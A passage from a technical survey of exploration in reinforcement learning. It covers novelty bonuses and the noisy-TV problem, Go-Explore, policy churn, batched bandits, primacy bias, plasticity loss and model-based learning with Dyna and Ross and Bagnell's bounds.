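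*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) turns this into a test called deep-sea exploration. A boat starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid and moves down one row at each step, either left or right. A chest in the bottom right corner holds either a treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of −1, with equal probability. Each move right along the diagonal gives a reward of −0.01/N. The boat has two controls, and the learner must find out in each square which one moves the boat right.

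With N = 20, the common rules do very differently:

- A greedy learner avoids the chest, because the chest is worth zero on average and the trip costs something. It is unlikely ever to learn the best policy.
- A learner that values only the information from its next step does no better. Once it knows the controls in the first square, moving right offers no immediate information.
- Softmax and ε-greedy need on the order of 2²⁰ episodes.
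- An optimistic learner assumes there is treasure until it sees otherwise. It goes right wherever it knows how, so it learns the controls in at least one new diagonal square per episode and finishes within 20 episodes.
- A Thompson sampler draws one complete guess about the grid before each episode. Half its guesses include treasure, so it expects to finish within 40 episodes.

Osband and colleagues call the behaviour of the optimistic and sampling learners *deep exploration*. It works because uncertainty about a distant square affects the choice of the first move. An optimistic learner can achieve this by adding a bonus b(s, a) for uncertainty to the reward r when it computes long-run values:

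Q(s, a) = r + b(s, a) + γ × (the highest Q in the next state).

Here γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a bonus 20 steps away adds 82% of its size to the value of a move that leads there. A Thompson sampler gets the same effect only if it keeps one draw for the whole episode. If it made a new draw at every step, it would turn back as often as it continued.

For problems small enough to list every state, Osband and colleagues prove that their sampling method's regret over L episodes is at most about H√(SAHL), averaged over a prior and ignoring logarithmic factors. S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps per episode. The number of episodes needed to bring the average regret per episode below a given level therefore grows at most in proportion to H³SA, which is polynomial in the length of the task. But because the bound grows with S,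 it isn't useful for a game played from screen pixels, which has far too many possible states.

### Bonuses for novelty

In large problems, the usual approach is to train the system on the reward r_ext + β·r_int, where r_ext is the task's own reward, r_int is a bonus for novelty and β sets the bonus's weight. Ordinary reinforcement learning then propagates the bonus back to the value estimates of earlier states. The main bonuses differ in how they measure novelty.

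**Visit counts.** The bonus is 1/√n(s) or 1/n(s), where n(s) is the number of visits to state s. A large system rarely sees exactly the same state twice, so it can instead use a *pseudo-count* from a model that estimates how common each state is. Let ρ be the model's probability for s, and ρ′ the probability after training on s once more. The pseudo-count is ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ). For a state seen once in 100 steps, ρ = 1/100 and ρ′ = 2/101, and the formula gives 1, the true count. For a state that only resembles earlier ones, the pseudo-count depends on which states the model treats as similar.

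**Prediction error.** A network predicts the next state, and the bonus is the squared distance between the predicted and actual states. The *intrinsic curiosity module* (ICM) measures this distance in learned image features, which it trains to keep mainly what the agent's actions affect.

**Random network distillation (RND)** keeps a network f with random weights fixed and trains a second network f̂ to reproduce f's output on the states the agent visits. The bonus for a state s is ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖², which tends to be large for states unlike those in the training data.

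**Ensemble disagreement.** Several networks learn to predict the same quantity, and the exploration bonus is the variance of their predictions. The bonus should be small where training data has made their predictions similar.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four reasons a prediction may be wrong. The network may have seen too few similar examples, the outcome may be random, the network may lack the information or capacity to predict it, or training may have failed to find the right weights. Only the first reason makes a state worth exploring, but a bonus based on prediction error rewards all four.

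### The noisy TV

Randomness causes the best-known failure, called the *noisy-TV problem*. An agent that gets a bonus for prediction error keeps getting that bonus from a television showing random images, because no amount of data makes the next image predictable.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested the thought experiment in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. Their agent started in one room of a nine-room maze and received a reward only at the goal in the farthest room. Without a bonus, it never found the goal. With a prediction-error bonus, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. Learning slowed drastically when the researchers added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random, though in some long runs the agent eventually reached the goal consistently.

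Burda and colleagues tested both fixed random features and features trained to represent what the agent can control. The trained features can filter out random events that have nothing to do with the agent, but in the maze the agent itself changed the television channel. They had not seen the problem in their experiments on games, so the maze experiment shows that it can happen but not how common it is. They also point out that the problem doesn't require true randomness, because a model too weak to predict a regular process would also make errors that never go away.

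The first proposed remedy, which Schmidhuber suggested in 1991, was to reward the decrease in prediction error instead of the error itself (*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, 2021). A noisy television then stops producing reward once the agent's predictions stop improving. But measuring how much each new observation improves a large network takes a lot of computation.

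RND instead trains f̂ to predict a fixed network's output for the current image. This output is not random, so f̂ can in principle learn it exactly, even when the next image on the television is random. Using it as the target removes the error due to random outcomes, but *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) notes that a bonus may be robust to a television that flips among a few preset images and still trap the agent in front of one that shows endless new images. The agent keeps earning the bonus because each image is novel, even if it is useless for the task.

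The RND bonus is also harder to interpret than a count. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that the bonus is a distance on an arbitrary scale, and that how fast it shrinks with repeated visits depends on the details of training. An engineer who sees a bonus of 0.3 for some state can't tell whether the agent has been there five times or five hundred.

### Bonuses across Atari games

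Much of the evidence for novelty bonuses came from one Atari game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player crosses rooms full of traps and may need hundreds of correct steps between rewards. Burda and colleagues' best agent with RND often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Agents that followed only the bonus, without the game's score, still consistently found more than half the rooms.

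Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, asked whether such gains came from the bonuses or from the different agents and training budgets used with them. They added RND, ICM and two kinds of pseudo-count to the same agent, Rainbow, and trained it for 200 million frames per game. For comparison, they ran Rainbow with ε-greedy and with *NoisyNets*, which adds learned amounts of random noise to the network's weights.

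On *Montezuma's Revenge*, RND and the pseudo-counts averaged close to 5,000 points, far above ε-greedy. On the six other games that researchers had classed as hard to explore, the bonuses had no visible advantage. On *Gravitar*, one of those six, ε-greedy averaged 1,148 points after 50 million frames, while the best bonus averaged 991. Across all 60 games, only NoisyNets improved on ε-greedy overall. The bonuses raised scores on some games and lowered them about as much on others. One of the pseudo-counts raised the 50-million-frame score on *Seaquest* from 4,916 to 19,228 but lowered it on *Robotank* from 62 to 5.

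Ali Taïga and colleagues also tested whether the choice of tuning game or too little training could explain the bonuses' poor results. They had tuned the bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge*, so they tuned two of them again on five other games and got much the same result. They then extended training to a billion frames on a selection of games. On the hard games in that selection, the extra data helped only RND, and only on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

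One explanation is that Rainbow replays surprising experiences more often during training, so it can learn from a reward it has seen only a few times without needing a bonus to send it back. The games were also labeled "hard" because an older, weaker agent failed at them. However, the comparison left out refinements that the original papers used alongside their bonuses, including RND's separate value estimates for the bonus and the score. The study therefore shows that the bonus formulas alone don't improve performance in general, though the complete methods still might.

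### Losing the frontier

*Montezuma's Revenge* and the other hard games still had large rewards that no agent trained with a bonus had reached. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to two problems. The first is *detachment*, in which an agent loses track of a promising area. The agent may explore part of a corridor, use up the novelty bonus there and turn to another part of the game. By the time it finishes there, its network may have forgotten how to reach the end of the corridor, and no bonus remains on the route to draw it back.

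In *derailment*, the agent's own exploration stops it from getting back to the frontier. Suppose the route there takes 100 precise moves and any random move ruins the attempt. The agent arrives 37% of the time if 1% of its moves are random, but only about once in 38,000 attempts if 10% are.

Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and the best known route to each. It groups similar screens into one cell by shrinking the image, so that the archive doesn't fill up with near-duplicates. The method then repeats three steps:

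1. Pick a cell from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
2. Return to it without any exploration.
3. Explore from there with random actions, and add any new cells or better routes to the archive.

The original paper, *Go-Explore* (2019), compares this to lighting a house by turning on the lights in one room, then in the adjacent rooms, and so on. In the main Atari experiments, Go-Explore returned to a cell by restoring a saved simulator state. It then used its best routes as demonstrations to train a policy that could cope with random disturbances.

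The trained policies averaged 43,791 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the previous best was 11,618, and 6,954 on *Pitfall*, where earlier algorithms had scored nothing under the same rules. On *Gravitar*, where the bonuses had failed to beat ε-greedy, they averaged 7,588 against a previous best of 3,906. In a simulated task that rewarded a robot arm only for putting an object on a particular shelf, Go-Explore found successful routes to all four shelves. A visit-count bonus that used the same cells found none in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used. Both methods measured novelty in the same way, so the difference must lie in how they used that measure.

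A system can jump back to a saved state in a simulator, but not when it deals with real customers in a shop. Ecoffet and colleagues also tested a version that learns a policy for returning to a chosen cell, which removes the need to restore states. Both versions need a sensible way to group similar situations into cells. The archive becomes unmanageable if every frame is its own cell, and there is no frontier to return to if all frames share one.

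### What newer methods changed

These experiments date from 2018 to 2021, and several of the problems now have more specific remedies. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) returns to the 1991 idea of rewarding improvement, in a form meant to be practical for training a world model, a learned predictor of what follows from an action. It tests this on a 30 × 30 grid where half the squares show a new random pattern of 200 black or white pixels on every visit. The best possible prediction for each pixel is 0.5, which leaves a total error of √200 × 0.5 ≈ 7.07. Once the predictor has learned to predict 0.5, a bonus for error stays at about 7.07 in the random half, while a bonus for improvement falls to zero there.

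*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) studies why ensembles and similar methods often fail to give neural networks useful optimism. In a small regression problem, ten ensemble members agreed in the gaps between clusters of data, where uncertainty should have been high. To fix this, the researchers add a different fixed random function to each prediction. The network learns to cancel this function near the data, and what remains elsewhere measures uncertainty. The engineer chooses how quickly the function varies, which determines how far from the data the uncertainty returns.

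They found a second problem when they carried this uncertainty back over many steps. In ordinary training, the random functions acted like noise in the reward and upset the value estimates. Their algorithm, DEVOTE, therefore learns the two separately and explores by maximising

b(s, a) + β·[u(s, a) + U(s, a)],

where b is the expected long-run reward, u is the uncertainty about the current action, and U is the uncertainty that the agent can reach later. This is the same idea as in the deep-sea example, with networks in place of tables. DEVOTE also partly resets some of its networks at intervals, because they otherwise lose the ability to follow a target that moves as the agent explores.

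Diaz-Bone and colleagues compared DEVOTE with four other methods on three tasks without any reward, where the aim was to reach as many different states as possible. All the methods used the same learner, and each result is an average of five runs. An entropy bonus alone reached few of the states in any task. RND improved on it in a deep-sea grid and with a simulated running robot, but failed in a spiral maze. Thompson sampling with an ensemble did well in the maze but helped little in the other two tasks. Optimism about a learned world model gave more consistent results across the three. DEVOTE matched the best method in the deep-sea grid and beat all of them on the other two tasks. It also earned the highest reward on two harder control tasks, in which the agent had to give up an easy partial reward to find the full one.

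How well the older rules work still depends heavily on the task, as it did on Atari. DEVOTE's more even results come from five simulated tasks in which the agent receives a short list of numbers, such as positions and speeds. Its measure of uncertainty relies on the assumption that nearby numbers describe similar situations, which is less plausible for images or text. DEVOTE also comes with no guarantee about how fast it explores.

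### Exploration that nobody planned

A system can also explore without any rule for exploring. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often a network's greedy action changes during training. In typical Atari agents, a single update, based on a small batch of examples, changed the greedy action in roughly 10% of all states. Schaul and colleagues asked over 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would take, and the median guess was 1,000. Over ten million updates, the greedy action in an average state changes about a million times.

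Most of these changes don't improve the policy. On *Pong*, about 5% of greedy actions still changed at each update after the agent's score had levelled off. But the changes, which Schaul and colleagues call *policy churn*, make the agent try many different actions. To measure the effect, they trained a DoubleDQN agent with and without its usual 1% of random actions, and with and without most of the churn. They reduced the churn by having the agent act with an older copy of its network, refreshed only every 120,000 frames.

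After the usual random phase in the first 2% of training, the agent still did well in many games without random actions. With less churn but some random actions, it sometimes did worse. With less churn and no random actions, its performance often collapsed. The lock-in theorems assume an exact best fit to the data, but a network's errors change from one update to the next, so a nominally greedy agent keeps trying different actions.

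Churn may also have advantages over ε-greedy noise. One network tends to make related choices in successive states, so the agent can follow an unusual course for several steps, whereas with ε-greedy noise the next greedy action often undoes a random one. Churn probably also favours actions whose estimated values are close to the highest. This is useful when some actions are disastrous, but it makes the agent less likely to try an action whose value it has badly underestimated.

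Schaul and colleagues attribute churn to the combination of a noisy training process and a network in which each update can affect every state. Churn persisted when they kept the training data fixed, and fell sharply when they trained only a linear model. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) argues that changes in the value estimates and in the policy cause further changes in each other and bias learning, and proposes ways to reduce them. Reducing these changes could make training more stable but also accidentally remove exploration that the agent depended on.

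How much churn reaches the data depends on how often the acting network changes. In the collapse experiment, the acting network was refreshed every 120,000 frames, or 7,500 training updates. Refreshing it at least every 1,000 updates or so restored most of the benefit. A shop that deploys one network each morning uses that version all day, however many times the greedy choices changed during the night's training.

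## Update schedules and networks that stop learning

The camping shop replaces its recommender every morning, so data collected during the day doesn't affect recommendations until the next morning. If the first 50 visitors who see the kettle ignore it, the shop still uses the same policy for the other 5,000 visitors that day. Even after the next update, the new records help only if the network learns from them, and some networks lose the ability to learn.

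### How many updates a bandit needs

A *batch* is a run of rounds in which the learner can use only the results of earlier batches. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, studied batches because doctors in clinical trials treat patients in groups and use the results from one group to design the next. Their policies split each batch equally between two treatments until a statistical test shows that one is clearly worse. The final batch goes entirely to the treatment that looks better, because there is no later batch in which to use the results of further experiments.

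Suppose the shop has a million parcels to send and can update its choice of courier only once. It splits the first t parcels between the two couriers and then picks a winner. If one courier is much better, the trial loses up to about t on-time deliveries. If the couriers' rates differ by less than about 1/√t, sampling noise hides the difference, and the shop can lose about 1,000,000/√t on-time deliveries by choosing the wrong one. The two losses are equal at t = 10,000.

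With more updates, the first batch can be shorter, because the first test only has to catch large differences and later tests catch smaller ones. Over T rounds in M batches, the worst-case regret is about

T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))).

Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended this result to more than two actions. For a million rounds, their formulas give:

| Batches | Where each batch ends | Worst-case regret |
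|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000; 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700; 139,000; 1,000,000 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1,600; 63,000; 398,000; 1,000,000 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 1,250; 44,000; 263,000; 640,000; 1,000,000 | 1,250 |
| 1,000,000 | after every round | 1,000 |

The figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so only the comparison between rows is meaningful. The figure for five batches (four updates) is within 25% of the figure for updating after every round. Each extra batch roughly halves the gap between the exponent and its limit of 1/2, so about log log T batches are enough, which is 4.3 for a million rounds with base-2 logarithms. Gao and colleagues also prove that substantially fewer batches are not enough for any policy, even one that chooses the length of each batch based on the results so far.

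The updates have to come at the right times. With five equal batches, the shop would send 200,000 parcels instead of 1,250 before it could use any results.

In the worst case, the difference between the actions is small and hard to detect. When the difference is large, a learner that updates after every round has regret much lower than √T, and matching it takes more batches. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) shows that a number of batches proportional to log T is enough. Kalkanlı and Özgür (2021), in *Batched Thompson Sampling*, achieve this with Thompson sampling, without knowing T in advance.

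These guarantees assume that the policy keeps trying several actions within a batch. If the shop computed its UCB1 scores each morning and left them fixed all day, it would send every parcel that day with one courier. The guarantees also assume that the couriers' true rates never change.

### Why long tasks need more updates

A learner in a bandit problem can try every action from the start, but in a task with many steps it may need one policy just to find out how to reach the state where it can run its next experiment.

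For example, suppose a robot must choose correctly at each of 60 steps, with ten options per step, and an attempt ends at the first wrong choice. Each policy runs for a million attempts before the next one replaces it. Random choices get six steps right about once in a million attempts, so the first policy reveals the correct choices for roughly the first six steps. The second can repeat those six and find about six more. The robot therefore needs about ten policies, however cleverly it explores.

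Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this problem is general. They study tasks of H steps in which rewards and transitions are linear in d known features. If the number of attempts per policy is at most polynomial in the size of the problem, the number of policies must grow in proportion to H, apart from a logarithmic factor. If each policy must also be deterministic, the number must grow in proportion to dH. In the robot example, a deterministic policy tests only one option at the first unsolved step, even if it runs a million times, so up to nine policies may fail at each step.

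*Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for a task with a finite table of states and A actions, near-optimal regret over K episodes of H steps requires at least about H/log_A K + log log K batches. The log log K term is the bandit result. For the robot, the H/log_A K term is 60/6 = 10. The paper also gives an algorithm that needs about H + log log K batches.

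*Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term *deployment efficiency* for learning with few distinct data-collecting policies. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for robot control, changes its policy after every step, so it uses between 100,000 and a million policies on common benchmarks. The paper's method learned to control four simulated robots with 5 to 10 policies, each of which collected 100,000 or 200,000 steps of data. It practised in a learned world model between deployments and kept each new policy close to the last. Under the same limit, SAC and several offline methods often made no progress. The robots earn reward for any forward movement, so they get feedback without first completing a long sequence of actions. Huang and colleagues' theorem rules out such a small, fixed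 number of policies for long tasks in general.

Language models can also manage with infrequent updates in some settings. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of its own answers to maths problems, one correct and one incorrect. They varied how often the copy that generated the answers received the newest weights. Accuracy on the Math500 test rose from 47.4% to 53.7% when the copy was never updated, 58.9% when it was updated every 100 training steps, and 58.7% when it was updated at every step. The standard errors were 1.2 to 1.6 points, so the last two results are indistinguishable. The pattern was similar on open-ended instructions, where updating every 10 steps did about as well as updating at every step. The original model could already solve nearly half the test problems, so frequent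 updates probably mattered less than they would for a task it could not do at all.

### Primacy bias

A loop can update often, collect useful data and still fail because its network no longer learns from new data. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) showed this with a simulated four-legged robot learning to run. The researchers let the robot's SAC agent collect 100 data points, updated its networks 100,000 times on those points, and then resumed normal training. After almost a million new data points, the agent still had not recovered. They use the term *primacy bias* for this tendency to overfit early experience at the expense of later learning.

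Nobody would train on 100 data points for so long in practice, so Nikishin and colleagues also tested a milder case. An agent that made nine updates per step, instead of the usual one, performed poorly. They then gave its stored data to an identical agent with new random weights, which quickly approached the best possible performance. The failed agent had the same settings and had also started with random weights, but it had no stored data at the start, so the data made the difference. The failed agent had collected useful data that its own networks could no longer use.

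They repair this by resetting the last few layers of the network to random values at regular intervals while keeping all the stored data. For SAC, whose networks are small, they reset every layer. With the best settings for each method, resets raised the average score by 26% on 26 Atari games, and by 31% and 34% for two algorithms on simulated control tasks. The agents usually recovered within a few thousand steps of a reset because they could relearn from the stored data. Deleting that data at each reset badly hurt performance.

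Resets helped most when the agent made many updates per step, and did little on tasks where the original agent already succeeded. Performance drops briefly after each reset, which matters if the agent is serving customers at the time. A shop can avoid the primacy bias by training its recommender from random weights every night, but not if it continues from yesterday's weights to save computation.

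### The tandem experiments

The new agent in Nikishin and colleagues' experiment could also act and collect its own data. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when an agent cannot. They trained two networks with the same architecture on the same data in the same order, starting from different random weights. The active network chose the actions that generated the data, while the passive network acted only in evaluations.

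Across 57 Atari games, the passive network generally did far worse. After 100 million steps, the two networks preferred different actions in over 75% of the situations in the data, on average. In about 12 games, the passive network greatly overestimated some actions, and these errors grew during training.

In a second version, the passive network started as an exact copy of a trained active network. The researchers froze the active network, which kept generating data, and trained only the copy. The copy's performance collapsed in all but the easiest games, even though it started with a good policy and trained on data from that policy.

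Ostrovski and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. Training the passive network on the active one's value estimates, instead of its own, closed only a small part of it. Extra updates on the same data made the passive network worse, so it was not undertrained. The passive network's relative performance improved when the active one took more random actions. The most effective change to the data was including some from the passive network's own actions. The gap shrank substantially when this made up 10–20% of the data and disappeared at 50%.

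They conclude that the main cause is how a network generalises to actions that rarely appear in the data. The active network corrects its overestimates by acting on them, as the greedy shop does. The passive network overrates different actions, which the active one rarely takes, so its errors remain. Whether a dataset is sufficient therefore depends on which network learns from it. A new model trained only on an old model's logs is in the passive position until it starts to act.

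### Loss of plasticity in recent work

*Loss of plasticity* is a decline in a network's ability to learn from new data. It differs from forgetting, in which the network loses what it learned earlier. Plasticity loss can arise from the primacy bias, but also from long training on plentiful data.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, measured plasticity loss in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting embeddings. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (word pieces) per language, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a temporary copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly the copy's errors fell.

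At first, most of the larger models learned Vietnamese faster after each cycle, because practice with other languages helped. Eventually every model learned it more slowly. The decline began after the first cycle for the two smallest models and after the seventh for one with 83 million parameters. The amount of training before the decline grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.83, so doubling a model's size multiplies that amount by about 1.8. If this trend holds, the decline would begin at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion.

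The extrapolation goes far beyond the models tested, and the effects were small, often about a percent. But three of the models also declined when all eight languages were mixed throughout, so abrupt changes in the data are not the only cause. Tests for large weights, inactive units and abnormal attention patterns found none that explained the decline in every model.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, repeated the heavy-training experiment on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. After 200 updates on one small batch, the model's maths performance did not recover, even after training on all the remaining data. Resetting a language model to random weights would erase most of what it knows, so their fix moves the weights partway back to the original model's.

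Loss of plasticity does not explain every failure to learn. Bordne and Biedenkapp added noise to three simulated control tasks in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder tasks, but in the most difficult noisy settings the main problem was unstable value estimates. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues found in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that the amount of random noise in a policy's actions significantly affects how much plasticity its network loses. Changing the exploration noise may therefore change both the data and the network's ability to learn from it.

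### Telling missing data from failed learning

Suppose two shops look the same to a customer because both don't recommend the kettle, although it would sell well. The first shop's log contains no kettle displays. The second shop's log contains 500 displays and 60 clicks, a better rate than the tent's, but its network still predicts few clicks. The first shop needs to show the kettle to some visitors, and resetting its network wouldn't help. The second needs to reset or retrain its network, because more kettle displays might only add records that the network fails to use.

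The first check is to search the log for attempts that reached the goal. In one control task with rare rewards, Nikishin and colleagues found that an agent that had learned nothing had still reached the goal in about 2% of its attempts. With resets, the agent solved the task without any change to exploration.

If the log is too complex to search, an engineer can repeat the experiment with the failed agent's data. The engineer gives the same data to the old network and to a new one with random weights, then lets both act and train for the same additional time. If only the new network succeeds, the data was adequate and the old network had failed to learn from it.

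If both networks fail, the data may still be adequate for a different network or training method, as the tandem experiments show. The next step is to add the data that seem to be missing, for example by showing the kettle to a few thousand randomly chosen visitors, and to train both networks on the larger dataset. If both now succeed, the problem was missing data. If only the new network succeeds, data were missing and the old network had also stopped learning.

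*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023) offers a test that keeps what the network already knows. It freezes the last part of a copy of the network, h, and replaces its output with

h(z) + h₁(z) − h₂(z),

where z is the output of the earlier layers and h₁ and h₂ are new parts with identical random weights. They cancel at first, so the agent's behaviour doesn't change. Only h₁ then trains, which gives the agent fresh capacity to learn. On the Atari game *Space Invaders*, the modified agent improved faster than the original late in training, a sign of lost plasticity. On *Robotank*, the test found no such problem.

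Disagreement within an ensemble can be a sign of missing data. *Adaptive Policy Prior in the Era of Experience*, a post about learning from fixed datasets, gives an example in which an ensemble's reward estimates vary widely for an action absent from the data. But agreement doesn't prove that the data are present, as Diaz-Bone and colleagues' regression test showed.

Some experiments do not separate the two causes. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, with some digits much more common than others, and then continued with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct labels. The share of images the network could label correctly within several guesses fell during reinforcement learning, but it did not fall for a network that started this stage with random weights. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the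 difference to features from the first stage that barely change afterwards. But a network trained mostly on common digits also seldom guesses the rare ones, so it is seldom rewarded for them, whereas a random network starts with more varied guesses. Training both networks on the same guesses and rewards would show how much of the difference remains.

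## Exploration in model-based reinforcement learning

A model-based system acts, fits a world model to the stored outcomes, plans or practises inside that model, and then acts again with the new policy. Simulated steps require only computation, so such a system often needs far less real data than one that learns from real data alone. But the new policy also determines which real data the system collects next, so an error in the model can keep the system from collecting the data that would correct it.

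### Dyna and the missing shortcut

Richard Sutton introduced *Dyna*, an early architecture of this kind, in 1990. After each real step, a Dyna agent records where the step led, then takes several simulated steps in its model and learns from them as if they were real. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes a test in a small maze where only reaching the goal earns a reward. Halfway through its second trip, an agent without simulated steps had learned only the last move before the goal. An agent that took 100 simulated steps per real step had by then learned good moves for much of the maze, and it usually took the shortest route by its fourth trip.

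Sutton then changed the maze during training. In one experiment, a barrier closed the short route after 1,000 steps and a longer route opened. A greedy version called Dyna-Q reliably found the longer route after about 800 more steps. In another, the agent first learned a long route. After 3,000 steps a shortcut opened while the long route stayed open, but Dyna-Q never used the shortcut.

An agent tends to discover that it has overrated an action, because it tries the action, but not that it has underrated one. This agent overrated the blocked route, so it walked into the barrier and corrected its model. But it stayed away from the squares around the shortcut because it underrated them. Its model was correct about every step of the long route and wrong only about places the agent no longer visited. More simulated practice could not help, because every simulated step came from the same model.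 Occasional random moves would rarely help either, because the agent would have to make several specific moves in a row that its model rated as poor.

Sutton's remedy, Dyna-Q+, adds a bonus to the reward r of each simulated step:

r + κ√n,

where n is the number of steps since the agent last tried that action in that square for real, and κ is a small constant. With κ = 0.001, the bonus is 0.02 after 400 steps and 0.1 after 10,000. Because the agent earns the bonus in simulation, planning carries it back to earlier squares, and the agent can set out on a long detour to test one neglected move. Only Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut. The tests cost it a little reward while the maze stayed the same, and Sutton notes that in a maze that never changes, Dyna-Q+ would eventually do worse than Dyna-Q.

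The square root in Dyna's exploration bonus is a rule of thumb. In *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control*, Dayan and Sejnowski derive bonuses from a statistical model of the agent's uncertainty, using an approximation to dual control. They compare the result with Dyna in mazes with movable barriers.

### The risk of fitting a model once

Dyna's model is a table that can record any maze exactly. A helicopter's model is always an approximation, and its errors matter most where the planner relies on it. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analysed an engineer who collects data once, fits the best available model and plans with it. They measure performance as cost, so lower is better. The planner's policy π̂ satisfies, for any other policy π′,

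J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ε_plan + ½ · [c(π̂) + c(π′)] · H · ε_model.

The terms are:

- J(π) is the expected total cost of policy π in the real system, with costs discounted by a factor γ per step.
- ε_plan is how much cheaper π′ is than π̂ inside the model. It is at most zero if the planner finds the model's best policy.
- ε_model is the model's average error on the distribution that produced the training data. For each situation and action, the error is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities of every possible next state.
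- c(π) is the coverage ratio of π, measured against the training data.
- H = γR/(1 − γ)², where R is the range of possible costs per step. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) arises because an error can occur at any step, and the other because each error can change all later costs.

The bound comes from three comparisons. The real cost of π̂ can exceed its cost in the model by at most ½ · c(π̂) · H · ε_model. In the model, π̂ costs at most ε_plan more than π′. The cost of π′ in the model can exceed its real cost by at most ½ · c(π′) · H · ε_model.

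Suppose γ = 0.99 and each step costs between 0 and 1, so a policy's total cost is at most 100. H is then 9,900. With a perfect planner, an average error of 0.001 and both coverage ratios equal to 1, π̂ costs at most 9.9 more than π′. If c(π̂) is 50, this bound rises to about 252, which is uninformative because it exceeds the maximum total cost. Ross and Bagnell show that the bound is tight, meaning that it holds with equality in some cases.

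The ratio c(π′) is unavoidable in any learning from a fixed log. The ratio c(π̂) is more troublesome because the planner chooses π̂ after data collection has ended, and it tends to choose policies that lead to places the log covers poorly. Suppose a delivery robot has one familiar route that takes 10 minutes and 100 untried routes that each actually take 12. If the model's estimates for the untried routes have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, the lowest estimate will typically be about 7 minutes. The planner picks that route, which then takes 12 minutes. Researchers call this *model exploitation*. It happens even if the errors are as often too high as too low, because the planner searches for the lowest estimate.

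Evenly spread data protect against this, but the coverage ratio can then be as large as the number of state-action pairs. Real machines also can't start from arbitrary states. An engineer who can only collect data by running an existing policy may end up with a new policy that is arbitrarily worse than the old one.

### Adding data from the planner's own policy

If the robot drives the route that seemed to cost 7, it learns that the route costs 12. Control engineers have long worked this way, testing a controller and collecting more data where it fails. Ross and Bagnell turned the practice into an algorithm with a guarantee. It needs an exploration distribution ν, a fixed source of useful situations and actions such as an expert's demonstrations. Each round has three steps:

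1. Plan a policy πₙ with the current model.
2. Collect a batch of real transitions, about half of them from ν and half from running πₙ.
3. Add the batch to all earlier data and refit the model.

For the best policy in the resulting sequence, the bound becomes

J(best) ≤ J(π′) + ε_plan + c(π′) · H · (ε_class + ε_excess),

where ε_plan is now an average over rounds and c(π′) measures coverage by ν alone. The term ε_class is the average error that the best single model in the class would make on the pooled data. The term ε_excess is how much worse the successive models did than that single model, and it shrinks to zero with a suitable fitting method.

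The ratio c(π̂) no longer appears because every batch includes data from the current policy. Let e_own be the model's error on that policy's data and e_ν its error on the data from ν. The three comparisons now give an allowance of ½ · H · [e_own + c(π′) · e_ν]. Since c(π′) is at least 1, this is at most c(π′) · H · ½(e_own + e_ν). The term ½(e_own + e_ν) is the model's error on a batch drawn half from the current policy and half from ν.

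Data from ν must keep their share of the training pool in every round. When no model in the class fits everything, a fitting method sacrifices accuracy on rare data. If demonstrations make up 1% of the pool, the model can predict them badly and still have a low average error, and nothing in the model will then lead the planner to fly as the expert did. An earlier algorithm by Abbeel and Ng used the expert only in the first round.

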